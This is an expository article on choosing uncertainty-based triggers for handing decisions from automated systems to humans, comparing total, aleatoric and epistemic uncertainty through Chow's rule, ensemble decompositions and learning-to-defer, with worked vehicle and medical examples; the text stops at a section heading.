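# Which uncertainty should trigger a handover to a human: total, or only one of its two sources?

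## The two sources of uncertainty and what a handover is

In a handover, an automated system passes a decision, or control of a machine, to a person. Designers build handovers into medical screening software, self-driving cars, robots and language-model agents because these systems handle some cases badly on their own. The rule that decides when a handover happens is called the trigger. The system computes a score for each case and calls a person when the score passes a threshold. The score commonly measures uncertainty, which has two sources, chance in the outcome and gaps in what the system's model has learned. A trigger can count both sources or only one, and the choice changes which cases a person sees.

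In a pilot program in Utah, an AI agent processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs for patients with chronic conditions. Its confidence in a decision might be low because two treatments suit the patient about equally well and the medical literature favors neither, or because the training data held few patients like this one. Does the agent need to determine which is true before it calls a doctor? LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, described both situations to 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Of these, 59.8% said the two call for fundamentally different approaches to review, while 22.7% would approach both the same way. For the evenly balanced treatments, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options. For the unfamiliar patient, 36.9% wanted one, and 46.9% preferred to see the clinical data with no recommendation.

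These are stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system, and nobody measured whether patients would do better. The design behind the survey is still useful because it separates two decisions that are easy to confuse. Low confidence, whatever its source, sends the case to the clinician, and the source then determines what the clinician sees on the screen.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

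Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty from chance or noise that no amount of training data can remove if the model's inputs stay the same. The standard example is a coin flip. Someone who has watched a fair coin land ten thousand times can predict the next flip no better than someone who has watched it land a hundred times.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The possible answers are the same as for the coin, and a person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure of them, but looking the word up in a dictionary removes the uncertainty.

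Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the final prediction from both sources combined. Weather forecasts usually involve both. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best estimate based on little data. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home because of that 20% estimate faces both the one-in-five chance of rain and the risk that the true chance is higher.

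A single probability cannot show which source the uncertainty came from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two coins. One coin is known to be fair, so the probability of heads is one half. Nothing is known about the other coin, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" counts as equally likely. Averaging over all those biases also gives one half. To tell the two cases apart, a system needs the separate predictions that went into the average.

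### How an ensemble yields all three

Separate predictions usually come from an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task. Their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train each neural network on the whole dataset, but with different random starting weights and the examples in a different random order. They use five networks by default. To make a prediction, the system gives every network the same input and averages their output probabilities. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but this made the results worse. *probly* (2026), a current software library and benchmark, still builds its ensembles in much the same way, with ten networks.

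The recipe assumes that the networks will converge on the same prediction where data are plentiful, whatever their starting weights, but may differ where data are sparse. The spread between their predictions is therefore a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and the uncertainty within each network's own prediction is one for aleatoric uncertainty. A lone network has no spread, so this calculation always gives it an epistemic uncertainty of zero, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the same formulas work with other methods that produce a set of predictions, such as sampling many versions of one network's weights.

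Suppose a vehicle must decide whether the road ahead is clear, and five models each estimate the probability of an obstacle. For input A, all five give 0.30. This might be a familiar kind of shadow that had an obstacle in 30% of training examples. For input B, the models give 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.72. This might be a shape that the training data hardly covered. The average is 0.30 for both inputs, so if the system assumes "clear", its chance of error is 0.30 in each case.

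We can split that chance of error by treating the five models as equally likely to be right and asking how often the system would still err if it learned which one was right before it acted. For input A, every model gives 0.30, so the system would still assume "clear" and err with probability 0.30, all of which is aleatoric. For input B, if one of the first three models were right, the system would assume "clear" and err with probability 0.02. If one of the last two were right, it would assume "obstacle" and err with probability 0.28. The average is (3 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.28) / 5 = 0.124, which is the aleatoric part. The other 0.176 is epistemic, since it would vanish if the system knew which model was right.

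The same reasoning applies to other measures of uncertainty. Write *p* for the probability that one model gives and *q* for the average over all the models. With two possible outcomes, the split for the probability of error is

min(*q*, 1 − *q*) = average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) + epistemic part.

With more than two outcomes, one minus the largest probability takes the place of the minimum.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two outcomes it is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when the chances are even. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty:

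*H*(*q*) = average of *H*(*p*) + mutual information.

For input B, three models have an entropy of 0.141 bits and two have an entropy of 0.855 bits, so the average is 0.427 bits. The predictive entropy is 0.881 bits, so the mutual information is 0.454 bits.

For the variance, count an obstacle as 1 and a clear road as 0. The split then follows from the law of total variance:

*q*(1 − *q*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + average of (*p* − *q*)².

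Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived both the entropy split and the variance split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. The variance split also suits models that predict a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle. Each model outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

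| Measure | Total, A and B | Aleatoric, A | Epistemic, A | Aleatoric, B | Epistemic, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.427 | 0.454 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0924 | 0.1176 |

All of these splits follow from one construction. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, start from a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known. Total uncertainty is the expected loss when the system predicts from the average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the system learned the true probabilities first. The difference is epistemic uncertainty, which estimates the regret, or the extra loss from using the learned model instead of the best possible predictor on the same inputs. A penalty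 of one for each wrong answer produces the split for the probability of error. A logarithmic penalty produces the entropy split, and a squared penalty produces the variance split, doubled when there are two outcomes.

The measures do not always agree on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. For input B the epistemic share is 59% of the probability of error, 56% of the variance and 52% of the entropy. The gap can be larger. If the five models had given 0.15, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.45, which also average 0.30, "clear" would still be the more likely answer under every model. Learning which model was right would not change the decision, so the epistemic part of the error probability would be zero. The mutual information would be small but above zero, at 0.064 bits, because the models disagree about the odds. A designer who wants an epistemic trigger must therefore choose a measure, and should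 check whether it registers disagreements that leave the decision unchanged.

The totals for A and B don't have this problem because they depend only on the average, so a trigger on total uncertainty treats the two inputs alike under any of these measures. A trigger on epistemic uncertainty can call a person for B but never for A, even though the system is equally likely to be wrong about both. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* argues for reporting the parts separately because pairs like this have equal totals but very different underlying predictions. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) uses the total to decide which eye scans an expert should read, because either source can produce a wrong diagnosis. These positions are compatible, since fully describing a prediction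 may require separating the two sources, while deciding whether to call someone does not.

The zero for input A may understate its epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two gaps, one between the trained model and the best model its design allows, and one between that best model and the ideal predictor. Five networks of the same design share the second gap, so their disagreement may not reveal it. This is one of several reasons to doubt how well such estimates separate the two sources.

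### "Irreducible" depends on the inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of input features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when the model receives a single feature. More training examples cannot settle which class a new point in the overlap belongs to, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. When they add a second feature, a boundary can separate the two classes, and the uncertainty can be resolved.

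Input A could behave in the same way. If the five models receive only a camera image, 0.30 may be the best probability anyone could get from it. A radar reading might separate the three in ten scenes that contain an obstacle from the seven that do not. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Adding features therefore generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, at least until there is enough training data for the larger model. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly describe aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible given the observation model" and call the split of predictive entropy a modeling convention rather than a property of the data.

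A high aleatoric score means that more training data of the same kind will not help the model. The person who takes over may still do better if they have information that the model never received.

### Forms of handover

Handovers differ in what the person receives and in what happens while that person is deciding. The mildest form is referral, in which the system passes a case on for review. In the eye-screening setup of Band and colleagues, a model examines a photograph of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. If the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, the system accepts the diagnosis without review. Otherwise it sends the scan to a medical expert. This is selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases where its uncertainty is lowest and passes on the rest. The share of cases the system keeps is its coverage,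 so if experts read the most uncertain fifth of the scans, coverage is 80%. The image does not change while it waits, so the expert can study the same evidence the model had.

Asking for approval interrupts a task already under way. It is the typical form of handover for language-model agents, which carry out a series of steps such as searching, writing files or sending messages. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes systems that withhold the next step until a person clarifies, confirms or adds something. Some ask when several next actions remain plausible. Others ask when a software tool requires a detail that is still unresolved, such as the date of a flight the agent is about to book. The person may decide only that one point before the agent resumes. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, also lists agents that learn when to hand control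 back to the user entirely.

Giving up control of a moving machine is the most demanding form of handover, because the situation keeps changing during the transfer. UNECE, the United Nations economic commission that sets many international vehicle rules, regulates such handovers in automated lane keeping systems. When one of these systems issues a "transition demand", a call for the driver to take over, it must immediately suspend any on-board display that the driver was using for something other than driving. In June 2026, UNECE also adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The person who takes over need not be sitting at the wheel. A British proposal for guidance on automated driving, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, deals with a car that meets someone directing traffic.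 It would allow some systems to transfer control to a "fallback user", and it would also let manufacturers rely on remote intervention or have the person directing traffic drive the car.

Robots that handle objects need the same kind of handover, and some of their triggers use total uncertainty while others use epistemic uncertainty. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes robots that request a one-step correction when the entropy of the model's output is high. Either source of uncertainty can raise this entropy, so it is a measure of total uncertainty. The review also describes robots that call for help in response to novelty, an epistemic signal, when they reach a state for which the training demonstrations offer no behavior to imitate.

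Sending a handover request does not by itself transfer control, whichever score triggers it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks for a record of who or what was in control, when authority changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took over. Without that last item, the machine may release control while the operator still expects it to act.

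## Why the cost of errors points to total uncertainty

Even a smooth handover takes a person's time and delays the task, and the person may still get the case wrong. A system that acts alone avoids these drawbacks but risks an error of its own. Choosing a trigger means weighing the drawbacks against that risk, and in the simplest version of that comparison only total uncertainty matters.

### Chow's rule

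We can compare acting on the most likely answer with handing over by measuring both in units of the cost of one error. A wrong answer then costs 1, a right answer 0, and a handover *c*. We assume for now that *c* is the same for every case, although people are better at some cases than at others. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.70, acting on it has an expected cost of 0.30, so handing over has a lower expected cost whenever *c* is below 0.30.

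Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, presented this rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces it to a paper that Chow had published in 1957. In the notation of *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the system should hand over input *x* when

max η<sub>z</sub>(*x*) ≤ 1 − *c*(*x*),

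where η<sub>z</sub>(*x*) is the probability that *z* is the right answer and the maximum runs over all possible answers. With *c* = 0.15, the system keeps only the cases whose best answer has a probability above 0.85. If there are just two possible answers, the better one is wrong at most half of the time, so a handover that costs more than 0.5 is never worthwhile.

A case exactly on the threshold has an error probability of *c*. If *c* is 0.15 and a designer lowers the threshold slightly, so that another 1,000 such cases go to a person, the system will make about 150 fewer errors. The threshold is therefore the number of errors avoided per extra handover. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases handed over at each threshold, so a designer who trusts the probabilities can find it without checking any answers.

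Chow's rule uses the true probabilities, which no real system knows. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, point out that the classical rule accounts only for aleatoric uncertainty, since a system that knew the true probabilities would have nothing left to learn. For a system trained on limited data, they set out a Bayesian version. It averages the predictions of all the models that the training data leave plausible, and gives more weight to the more plausible ones. The system hands over when

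*T* = *A* + *E* > *c*.

*T* is the total uncertainty, measured as an expected loss, and *A* and *E* are its aleatoric and epistemic parts. When every wrong answer has a loss of 1, *T* is given by Chow's formula with the averaged probability in place of the true one.

The same rule works when the system predicts a quantity. Franc and Paplham fit a straight line to ten data points and use the squared error as the penalty. *T* is then the variance of the prediction, which is the sum of the noise in the data and the uncertainty about where the line runs. With a handover cost of 2, the system hands an input to a human when *T* exceeds 2, whichever part contributes more.

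### Why the source drops out

Averaging the models' predictions loses nothing that the decision needs. For input B in the obstacle example, three of the five models give a 0.02 chance that "clear" is wrong, and the other two give a 0.72 chance. The average chance of error is (3 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.72) / 5 = 0.30. We get the same number if we average the five predictions first and then read off the chance of error.

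This holds for any action and any table of losses. Write *w<sub>i</sub>* for the weight on model *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) for the probability it gives to outcome *y*, and ℓ(*a*, *y*) for the loss from action *a* when the outcome is *y*. Then

Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>y</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) ℓ(*a*, *y*) = Σ<sub>y</sub> *q*(*y*) ℓ(*a*, *y*), where *q*(*y*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* *p<sub>i</sub>*(*y*).

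The left side keeps the models separate, while the right side contains only their average. The handover cost *c* does not depend on the models. So if the models disagree more but their average stays the same, the comparison between acting and handing over does not change.

Now suppose a handover is 0.15 times as bad as an error, and the system receives 1,000 inputs like A and 1,000 like B. Each input it keeps adds 0.30 errors on average, and each input it hands over adds the equivalent of 0.15 errors.

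| Trigger, with a threshold of 0.15 | Score for A | Score for B | Handed over | Expected cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.30 | A and B | 300 |
| Aleatoric only | 0.30 | 0.124 | A | 450 |
| Epistemic only | 0 | 0.176 | B | 450 |
| No handovers | – | – | neither | 600 |

Each single-source trigger misses half of the possible saving, and changing its threshold would not fix this. No epistemic threshold above zero would catch A. An aleatoric threshold of 0.12 would catch both inputs, but it would also hand over a familiar case with an error probability of 0.13, which the system should keep because a handover costs 0.15.

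### When nobody can put a price on a handover

A hospital may be unable to say how many minutes of a radiologist's time are worth one missed tumor. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the harm from an error and the effort of a handover can be measured in different physical units, and they study two ways to avoid comparing them. A designer can set the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the system keeps and keep as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases the system keeps (its coverage) and make the error rate among them as low as possible.

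Franc and colleagues proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as a stated penalty for rejecting a case. The system keeps cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and rejects those above it. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, it may have to accept a random share of them. Only the way to find the threshold differs. The result also holds for a classifier that is not the best possible one, as long as the score puts cases in the same order as the expected loss of the classifier's actual predictions. The score can be in different units from the loss.

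Designers may not yet know what coverage they will use, meaning the share of cases the system keeps rather than hands to a human. They can still grade a ranking of cases across all levels of coverage by plotting the average loss on the kept cases against coverage and measuring the area under the curve. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) proves in Proposition 1 that the expected area is smallest when the system ranks cases by expected loss and keeps the lowest first.

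The proof adds up each case's weight in the average losses of all the kept groups. With *n* cases, the case in position *j* belongs to every kept group of size *j* or more, and it has weight 1/*k* in a group of size *k*. Its total weight is therefore 1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*n*, which shrinks as *j* grows. For three cases, the weights are about 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The weighted sum of losses is smallest when smaller losses get larger weights, so the safest case should come first.

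We can check this by adding an input C, for which all five models give a 0.20 probability of an obstacle. If we rank the inputs from least to most uncertain by total uncertainty, C comes first, with A and B tied behind it. The average loss is 0.20 with one case kept, 0.25 with two and 0.267 with all three. If we rank by aleatoric uncertainty, B comes first with a score of 0.124, and the average loss with one case kept is 0.30. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty puts B last but ties A and C, since both score zero.

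The proposition concerns the true expected loss, which the system can only estimate. The system's best estimate is the expected loss under the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues conclude that selective prediction should rank cases by total uncertainty, and that using only one of its parts can mislead. They add that researchers often evaluate aleatoric and epistemic measures with curves of this kind, though neither suits the task.

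### The measure has to match the loss

Total uncertainty has a different version for each loss function, and the proposition supports only the version that matches the loss the designer cares about. Suppose a camera system classifies each image as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a shadow, and all errors are equally bad. Its averaged probabilities are 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for one image, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for another. The first image has the higher chance of error, at 0.50 against 0.40, but the second has the higher entropy, at 1.37 bits against 1 bit, because its probabilities spread over three answers. If a person has time for only one image, an entropy trigger sends the second, even though the system is more likely to be wrong about the first.

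When there are only two possible answers and both errors carry the same penalty, entropy and the probability of error rank all cases in the same order, so this problem disappears. Hofman and colleagues tested matching the uncertainty measure to the penalty with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. They found that matching made the most difference when each wrong answer carried a penalty of one.

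Unequal penalties matter more for a vehicle, because missing an obstacle is usually far worse than stopping for a shadow. Suppose a missed obstacle costs 1 and a needless stop costs 0.2. For both A and B, acting on "clear" has an expected cost of 0.30, while stopping has an expected cost of 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14. Stopping is now the best action, and it costs less than a handover at 0.15, so the vehicle should handle both cases itself, even though its most likely answer, "clear", has a 30% chance of being wrong. A trigger based on that probability of error would hand both cases to a person unnecessarily.

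Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, build this match into the definition. They start from the decision and its loss function, find the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's beliefs, and define uncertainty as that lowest expected loss. In symbols,

*h*[*p*] = min<sub>a</sub> E<sub>z∼p</sub>[ℓ(*a*, *z*)],

where *p* is the averaged prediction and *z* the unknown outcome. Variance and entropy are special cases, and the vehicle's unequal penalties give 0.14. Two designers with different losses should therefore expect to use different measures of uncertainty for the same model. Under this definition, Chow's rule becomes an instruction to hand over when the uncertainty exceeds the price of a handover.

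### Refusing a decision and delaying it

Hüllermeier and Waegeman remarked in 2019 that the source of uncertainty might be irrelevant to an agent that has to make a decision. But they added that agents can often refuse or delay the decision, or act to reduce their uncertainty first. Their example of refusal was classification with a reject option, for which they cited Chow.

Chow's rule suggests that being able to refuse is not enough to make the source of uncertainty matter. If refusal has a fixed cost, it is just another action, and the vehicle still faces a forced choice, now between "clear", "obstacle" and "hand over". Proposition 1, which Hüllermeier co-authored, gives the same result for selective prediction.

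Delaying a handover can lower the expected cost if the system gets new information while it waits. Suppose the vehicle can query a larger model on a remote server, which was trained on many more scenes and can identify which of the five models is right. The query costs 0.02. For B, there is a 60% chance that the answer will be an obstacle probability of 0.02, in which case the vehicle can drive on at an expected cost of 0.02. There is a 40% chance that the answer will be 0.72. The vehicle should then hand over at a cost of 0.15, because even the better guess, "obstacle", would be wrong 28% of the time. The expected total is 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.092, which is less than the 0.15 for an immediate handover.

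For A, the query is a waste because all five models already agree. It would add 0.02 to the cost without providing any information, and the vehicle would still hand over, for a total cost of 0.17. The source matters here because it determines what the query is worth. But waiting is not always more valuable when the uncertainty is epistemic, since a radar reading might settle A. If the system could wait in more than one way, its designer has to compare what each would reveal and how much it would cost.

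### Should ignorance count for more than chance?

Many people will feel that B is worse than A, regardless of the average, because the system can estimate the odds in A but can barely identify its input in B. A cautious designer may therefore want to call a person sooner in B.

Suppose a fleet of vehicles, all running the same five models, meets input A 1,000 times and assumes "clear" each time. About 300 of those decisions will be wrong, and rarely fewer than 270 or more than 330. Now suppose the fleet does the same with the unfamiliar shape in B. There is a 60% chance that one of the first three models is right, in which case there will be about 20 errors. If one of the other two is right, there will be about 720. The average is again 300, but the actual number of errors will almost never be close to that.

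The errors in B occur together because they share a cause. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warned structural engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an engineer who treats it as chance may overlook the dependence. In the obstacle example, finding one obstacle in B raises the probability of an obstacle at the next encounter from 0.30 to 0.69, because it makes the two high predictions much more credible. In A, the probability stays at 0.30.

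Dependence between errors does not by itself justify more handovers. If 300 errors cost 300 times as much as one error, the expected cost of a batch is the sum of the expected costs of its cases, so A and B cost the same however the errors cluster. Dependence matters when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose that more than 400 errors would force a recall costing as much as another 500 errors, and that each handover costs 0.35 times as much as an error. Handing over all 1,000 cases in either batch would then cost 350. Acting on all the A cases has an expected cost of 300, since a recall is practically impossible. Acting on all the B cases has an expected cost of 500, with 300 from the errors and 200 from the 40% chance of a recall. The fleet should therefore act on the A cases and hand over the B cases.

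A case-by-case trigger would miss this difference, since 0.30 is below 0.35 for both inputs. The operator can still compare expected losses, but has to do so for the whole batch, because the recall occurs at that level. Whether clustered errors raise or lower the expected loss depends on how many errors trigger a recall. If 100 errors were enough, A would cause a recall almost every time and B only 40% of the time. The expected loss from acting would then be 800 for A and 500 for B. A rule that always adds a penalty for ignorance would wrongly treat B as the worse input in this case.

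The figure of 720 errors also assumes that nobody notices what is going wrong. If people handle the first ten B encounters and record whether there was an obstacle, the operator will almost certainly know which prediction to believe. At the original rate of 0.15 errors per handover, those ten count as 1.5 errors. The vehicles can then handle the other 990 cases alone if the low prediction is right, and people should take them if the high one is. The expected total for the whole batch is about 73 errors, less than half of the 150 for handing over every case. Handing over the first few cases of an unfamiliar input can therefore reduce the expected total by more than those handovers add to it. This benefit fades once the answer is known, and there is none if all 1,000 vehicles meet the shape before anyone can update them.

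### Ambiguity aversion

Some people would still prefer A in a single encounter, where there is no risk of a recall and nothing to learn. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices, because preferring the known urn when red wins implies a probability below one half, and preferring it when black wins implies a probability above one half.

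A designer can build this caution into a trigger by judging each action by the worst plausible model instead of the average. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention this minimax approach as an alternative to minimizing expected loss. The worst case of assuming "clear" is still 0.30 for A but 0.72 for B, so B looks much more dangerous.

The worst-case rule is appealing because there is some reason to doubt the averages. The 60% and 40% in the example come from counting networks that differ only in random details of their training, and nobody has observed that low predictions turn out right 60% of the time. But the worst-case rule makes the trigger depend on the most extreme network. Suppose nine networks give 0.02 and a tenth gives 0.72. The average is 0.09, so acting has a lower expected loss than a handover, at 0.15, yet the worst-case rule would trigger a handover because of one network.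 If the average is right, each such handover adds 0.06 of an error to the expected loss. It also takes up time that a person could have spent on a case like A, which has an error probability of 0.30.

A designer who distrusts the average should check it against evidence. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether the model should be trusted, and that designers need to check it against outside data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a photograph that an image-recognition network wrongly labeled "stone wall" with a certainty of 87.63%. At a handover cost of 0.15, Chow's rule would not have handed that image to a human. One such error proves little, because about one in eight predictions at that level should be wrong. But if test data showed that a quarter of them were wrong whenever the networks disagreed, the stated probabilities would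 be too confident for unfamiliar inputs. The designer should then correct the probabilities, which would raise the total uncertainty of those inputs to the right level.

### When a surcharge is justified

Total uncertainty already includes the epistemic part. A system can give that part extra weight by handing over when *T* + *sE* exceeds the threshold, where *T* is the total, *E* is the epistemic part and *s* is the extra weight. Suppose four models give 0.02 and one gives 0.62. The total is 0.14, just under a threshold of 0.15, and the epistemic part is 0.048. With *s* = 0.5, the score rises to 0.164 and the system hands the case to a person. A familiar input with the same total stays with the system.

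The earlier examples give two sound reasons for adding a surcharge. It can account for harm that grows faster than the number of shared errors, or for what the operator learns from the first few handovers. It can also serve as a stopgap for overconfident probabilities until someone corrects them. In each case the designer can estimate *s* from a cost or a measured error rate. A designer who adds a surcharge only from a general feeling that ignorance is worse than chance has no such basis for choosing *s*, and should at least know how many extra errors it will cause elsewhere.

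One further reason is an explicit limit on regret. A regulator might accept that some diagnoses are hard for everyone, but not that software does much worse than the best possible predictor on the same scans. A limit on regret alone leads to the epistemic-only trigger that Franc and Paplham derive. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, study what happens when a designer limits both the error rate and the regret, and wants the highest coverage within those limits. They prove that the best score is

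(1 − λ)*A* + λ*E*, with λ between ½ and 1.

At λ = ½, the epistemic and aleatoric parts have equal weight, so the ranking is the same as for total uncertainty. This is the ranking to use when only the limit on errors matters. At λ = 1, only the epistemic part remains. A surcharge of 50% corresponds to λ = 0.6. The aleatoric part never has more weight than the epistemic part, so no combination of these two limits leads to an aleatoric-only trigger.

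The theorem uses the true values of both parts, but a real system has only estimates. Paplhám and colleagues looked at two image datasets on which risk and regret ranked the cases clearly differently, so a surcharge could help. For the typical method, the best weighted sum of its two estimates came only 4% closer to the ideal trade-offs than its best single estimate on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other.

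## Allowing for what the human can do better

Chow's rule, in its simplest form, applies the same penalty to every handover. A penalty of 0.15 errors makes sense if the person has a one-in-ten chance of error on every case and the handover itself adds 0.05. But a person may struggle with the same cases as the model, so the penalty has to vary by case.

Write *T*(*x*) for the system's total uncertainty about input *x*, measured as an expected loss. Write *H*(*x*) for the expected loss if a person decides, and *k* for the cost of the handover itself. The system should hand over when

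*T*(*x*) > *H*(*x*) + *k*.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved a version of this rule in which every error has a penalty of 1 and handovers have none. The best possible system then defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed penalty β for each handover, plus a penalty α if the person is wrong.

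Input A in the obstacle example is a familiar kind of shadow with a 30% chance of an obstacle. A person who sees only the same camera image will also err 30% of the time. If *k* is 0.05, handing over to that person has an expected loss of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.30 for acting alone. A person who also has a radar screen might err only 8% of the time, which lowers the expected loss of a handover to 0.13. The right decision therefore depends on what the person can see, even though the model's uncertainty is the same in both cases.

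### How the fuller rule leads to each trigger

Suppose first that the person's expected loss is the same number *h* on every case, so the rule becomes *T*(*x*) > *h* + *k*. The right-hand side is constant, so this is a trigger on total uncertainty, and with *h* = 0.10 its threshold is the 0.15 used earlier. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved the same equivalence for training. Their objective uses the person's actual loss in place of the usual fixed penalty for rejecting a case, so the two objectives are the same when that loss is constant.

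Now suppose that the person does as well as anyone could on the system's own inputs. For input B, the unfamiliar shape, this person knows which of the five models is right. Their expected loss is therefore the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, *A*(*x*), which is 0.124 for B. Since total uncertainty is the sum of the aleatoric part and the epistemic part *E*(*x*), the rule becomes

*A*(*x*) + *E*(*x*) > *A*(*x*) + *k*, or simply *E*(*x*) > *k*.

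The aleatoric part cancels because the person would face it too. With *k* = 0.05, the system hands over B, whose epistemic part is 0.176, and keeps A, whose epistemic part is zero.

Most people fit neither description. Their expected loss is *A*(*x*) + *d*(*x*), where *d* is how much worse they do than the best possible predictor given the system's inputs, and is negative if they do better. The system should hand over when *E*(*x*) − *d*(*x*) > *k*. For A, the person with the radar screen has a *d* of 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22, which justifies a handover even though the epistemic part is zero.

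Writing the rule this way shows that the total-uncertainty trigger assumes the person has information the model lacks. A person who errs on 10% of every kind of case errs on only 10% of cases like A, where nobody could get the error rate below 30% from the camera image alone. A designer who chooses total uncertainty because "a person will sort it out" should be able to say what that extra information is.

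| Person who takes over | Cost of handing over A | Cost of handing over B | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 10% of all cases | 0.15 | 0.15 | A and B |
| Does as well as anyone could from the camera image | 0.35 | 0.174 | B |
| Has a radar reading that helps with A but not B | 0.13 | 0.35 | A |
| Does no better than the system on either | 0.35 | 0.35 | neither |

Acting alone gives a loss of 0.30 in every row. The model and its uncertainty scores are also the same in every row, but each of the four decisions is right for at least one of these people. A trigger that uses only the model's scores therefore cannot be right for all of them.

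### The regret rule

Franc and Paplham derived the epistemic trigger by changing the loss function, without modeling the person. Under their loss, a prediction incurs only its regret, which is its extra loss compared with an ideal predictor, and rejecting an input incurs a fixed loss δ. They proved that the best system rejects an input exactly when the expected regret, *E*(*x*), is greater than δ.

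The proof has two steps. First, for the inputs that the system keeps, the prediction doesn't affect the ideal predictor's loss, so the best prediction is the one that minimizes ordinary expected loss. Second, with that prediction, keeping an input carries an average penalty of *E*(*x*) and rejecting it carries a penalty of δ, so the system should choose the option with the smaller penalty. This is the same as the handover rule for a person who matches the ideal predictor, with δ in place of *k*.

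Franc and Paplham tested the theorem on simulated data. In each trial they drew a random cubic curve, sampled training points from it and added noise. The inputs clustered around zero, so there was little data near the ends of the curve. The variance of the noise rose from about 1.5 at *x* = −2 to 4.1 at *x* = 2. They compared three rules for rejecting inputs: one based on total uncertainty, one based on epistemic uncertainty, and one that fitted a single curve and ignored epistemic uncertainty. They scored each rule by the area under its curve of average regret against coverage. They repeated this for training sets of different sizes and averaged the results over 3,000 trials.

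The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every training set size. With few training points, the total-uncertainty rule did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. As the training set grew, noise came to make up most of the total, and the total-uncertainty rule performed more like the rule that ignored epistemic uncertainty.

The epistemic rule had an advantage in this experiment because the score was regret and, by the theorem, *E*(*x*) is the right quantity for minimizing regret. The Bayesian systems also knew the noise level and the distribution from which the curves came. The experiment therefore confirms the mathematics and shows how the two triggers diverge as data accumulate. It involved no people, so it is no evidence that a real expert comes close to the ideal predictor. Franc and Paplham left tests on real-world tasks to future research.

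### Learning to defer

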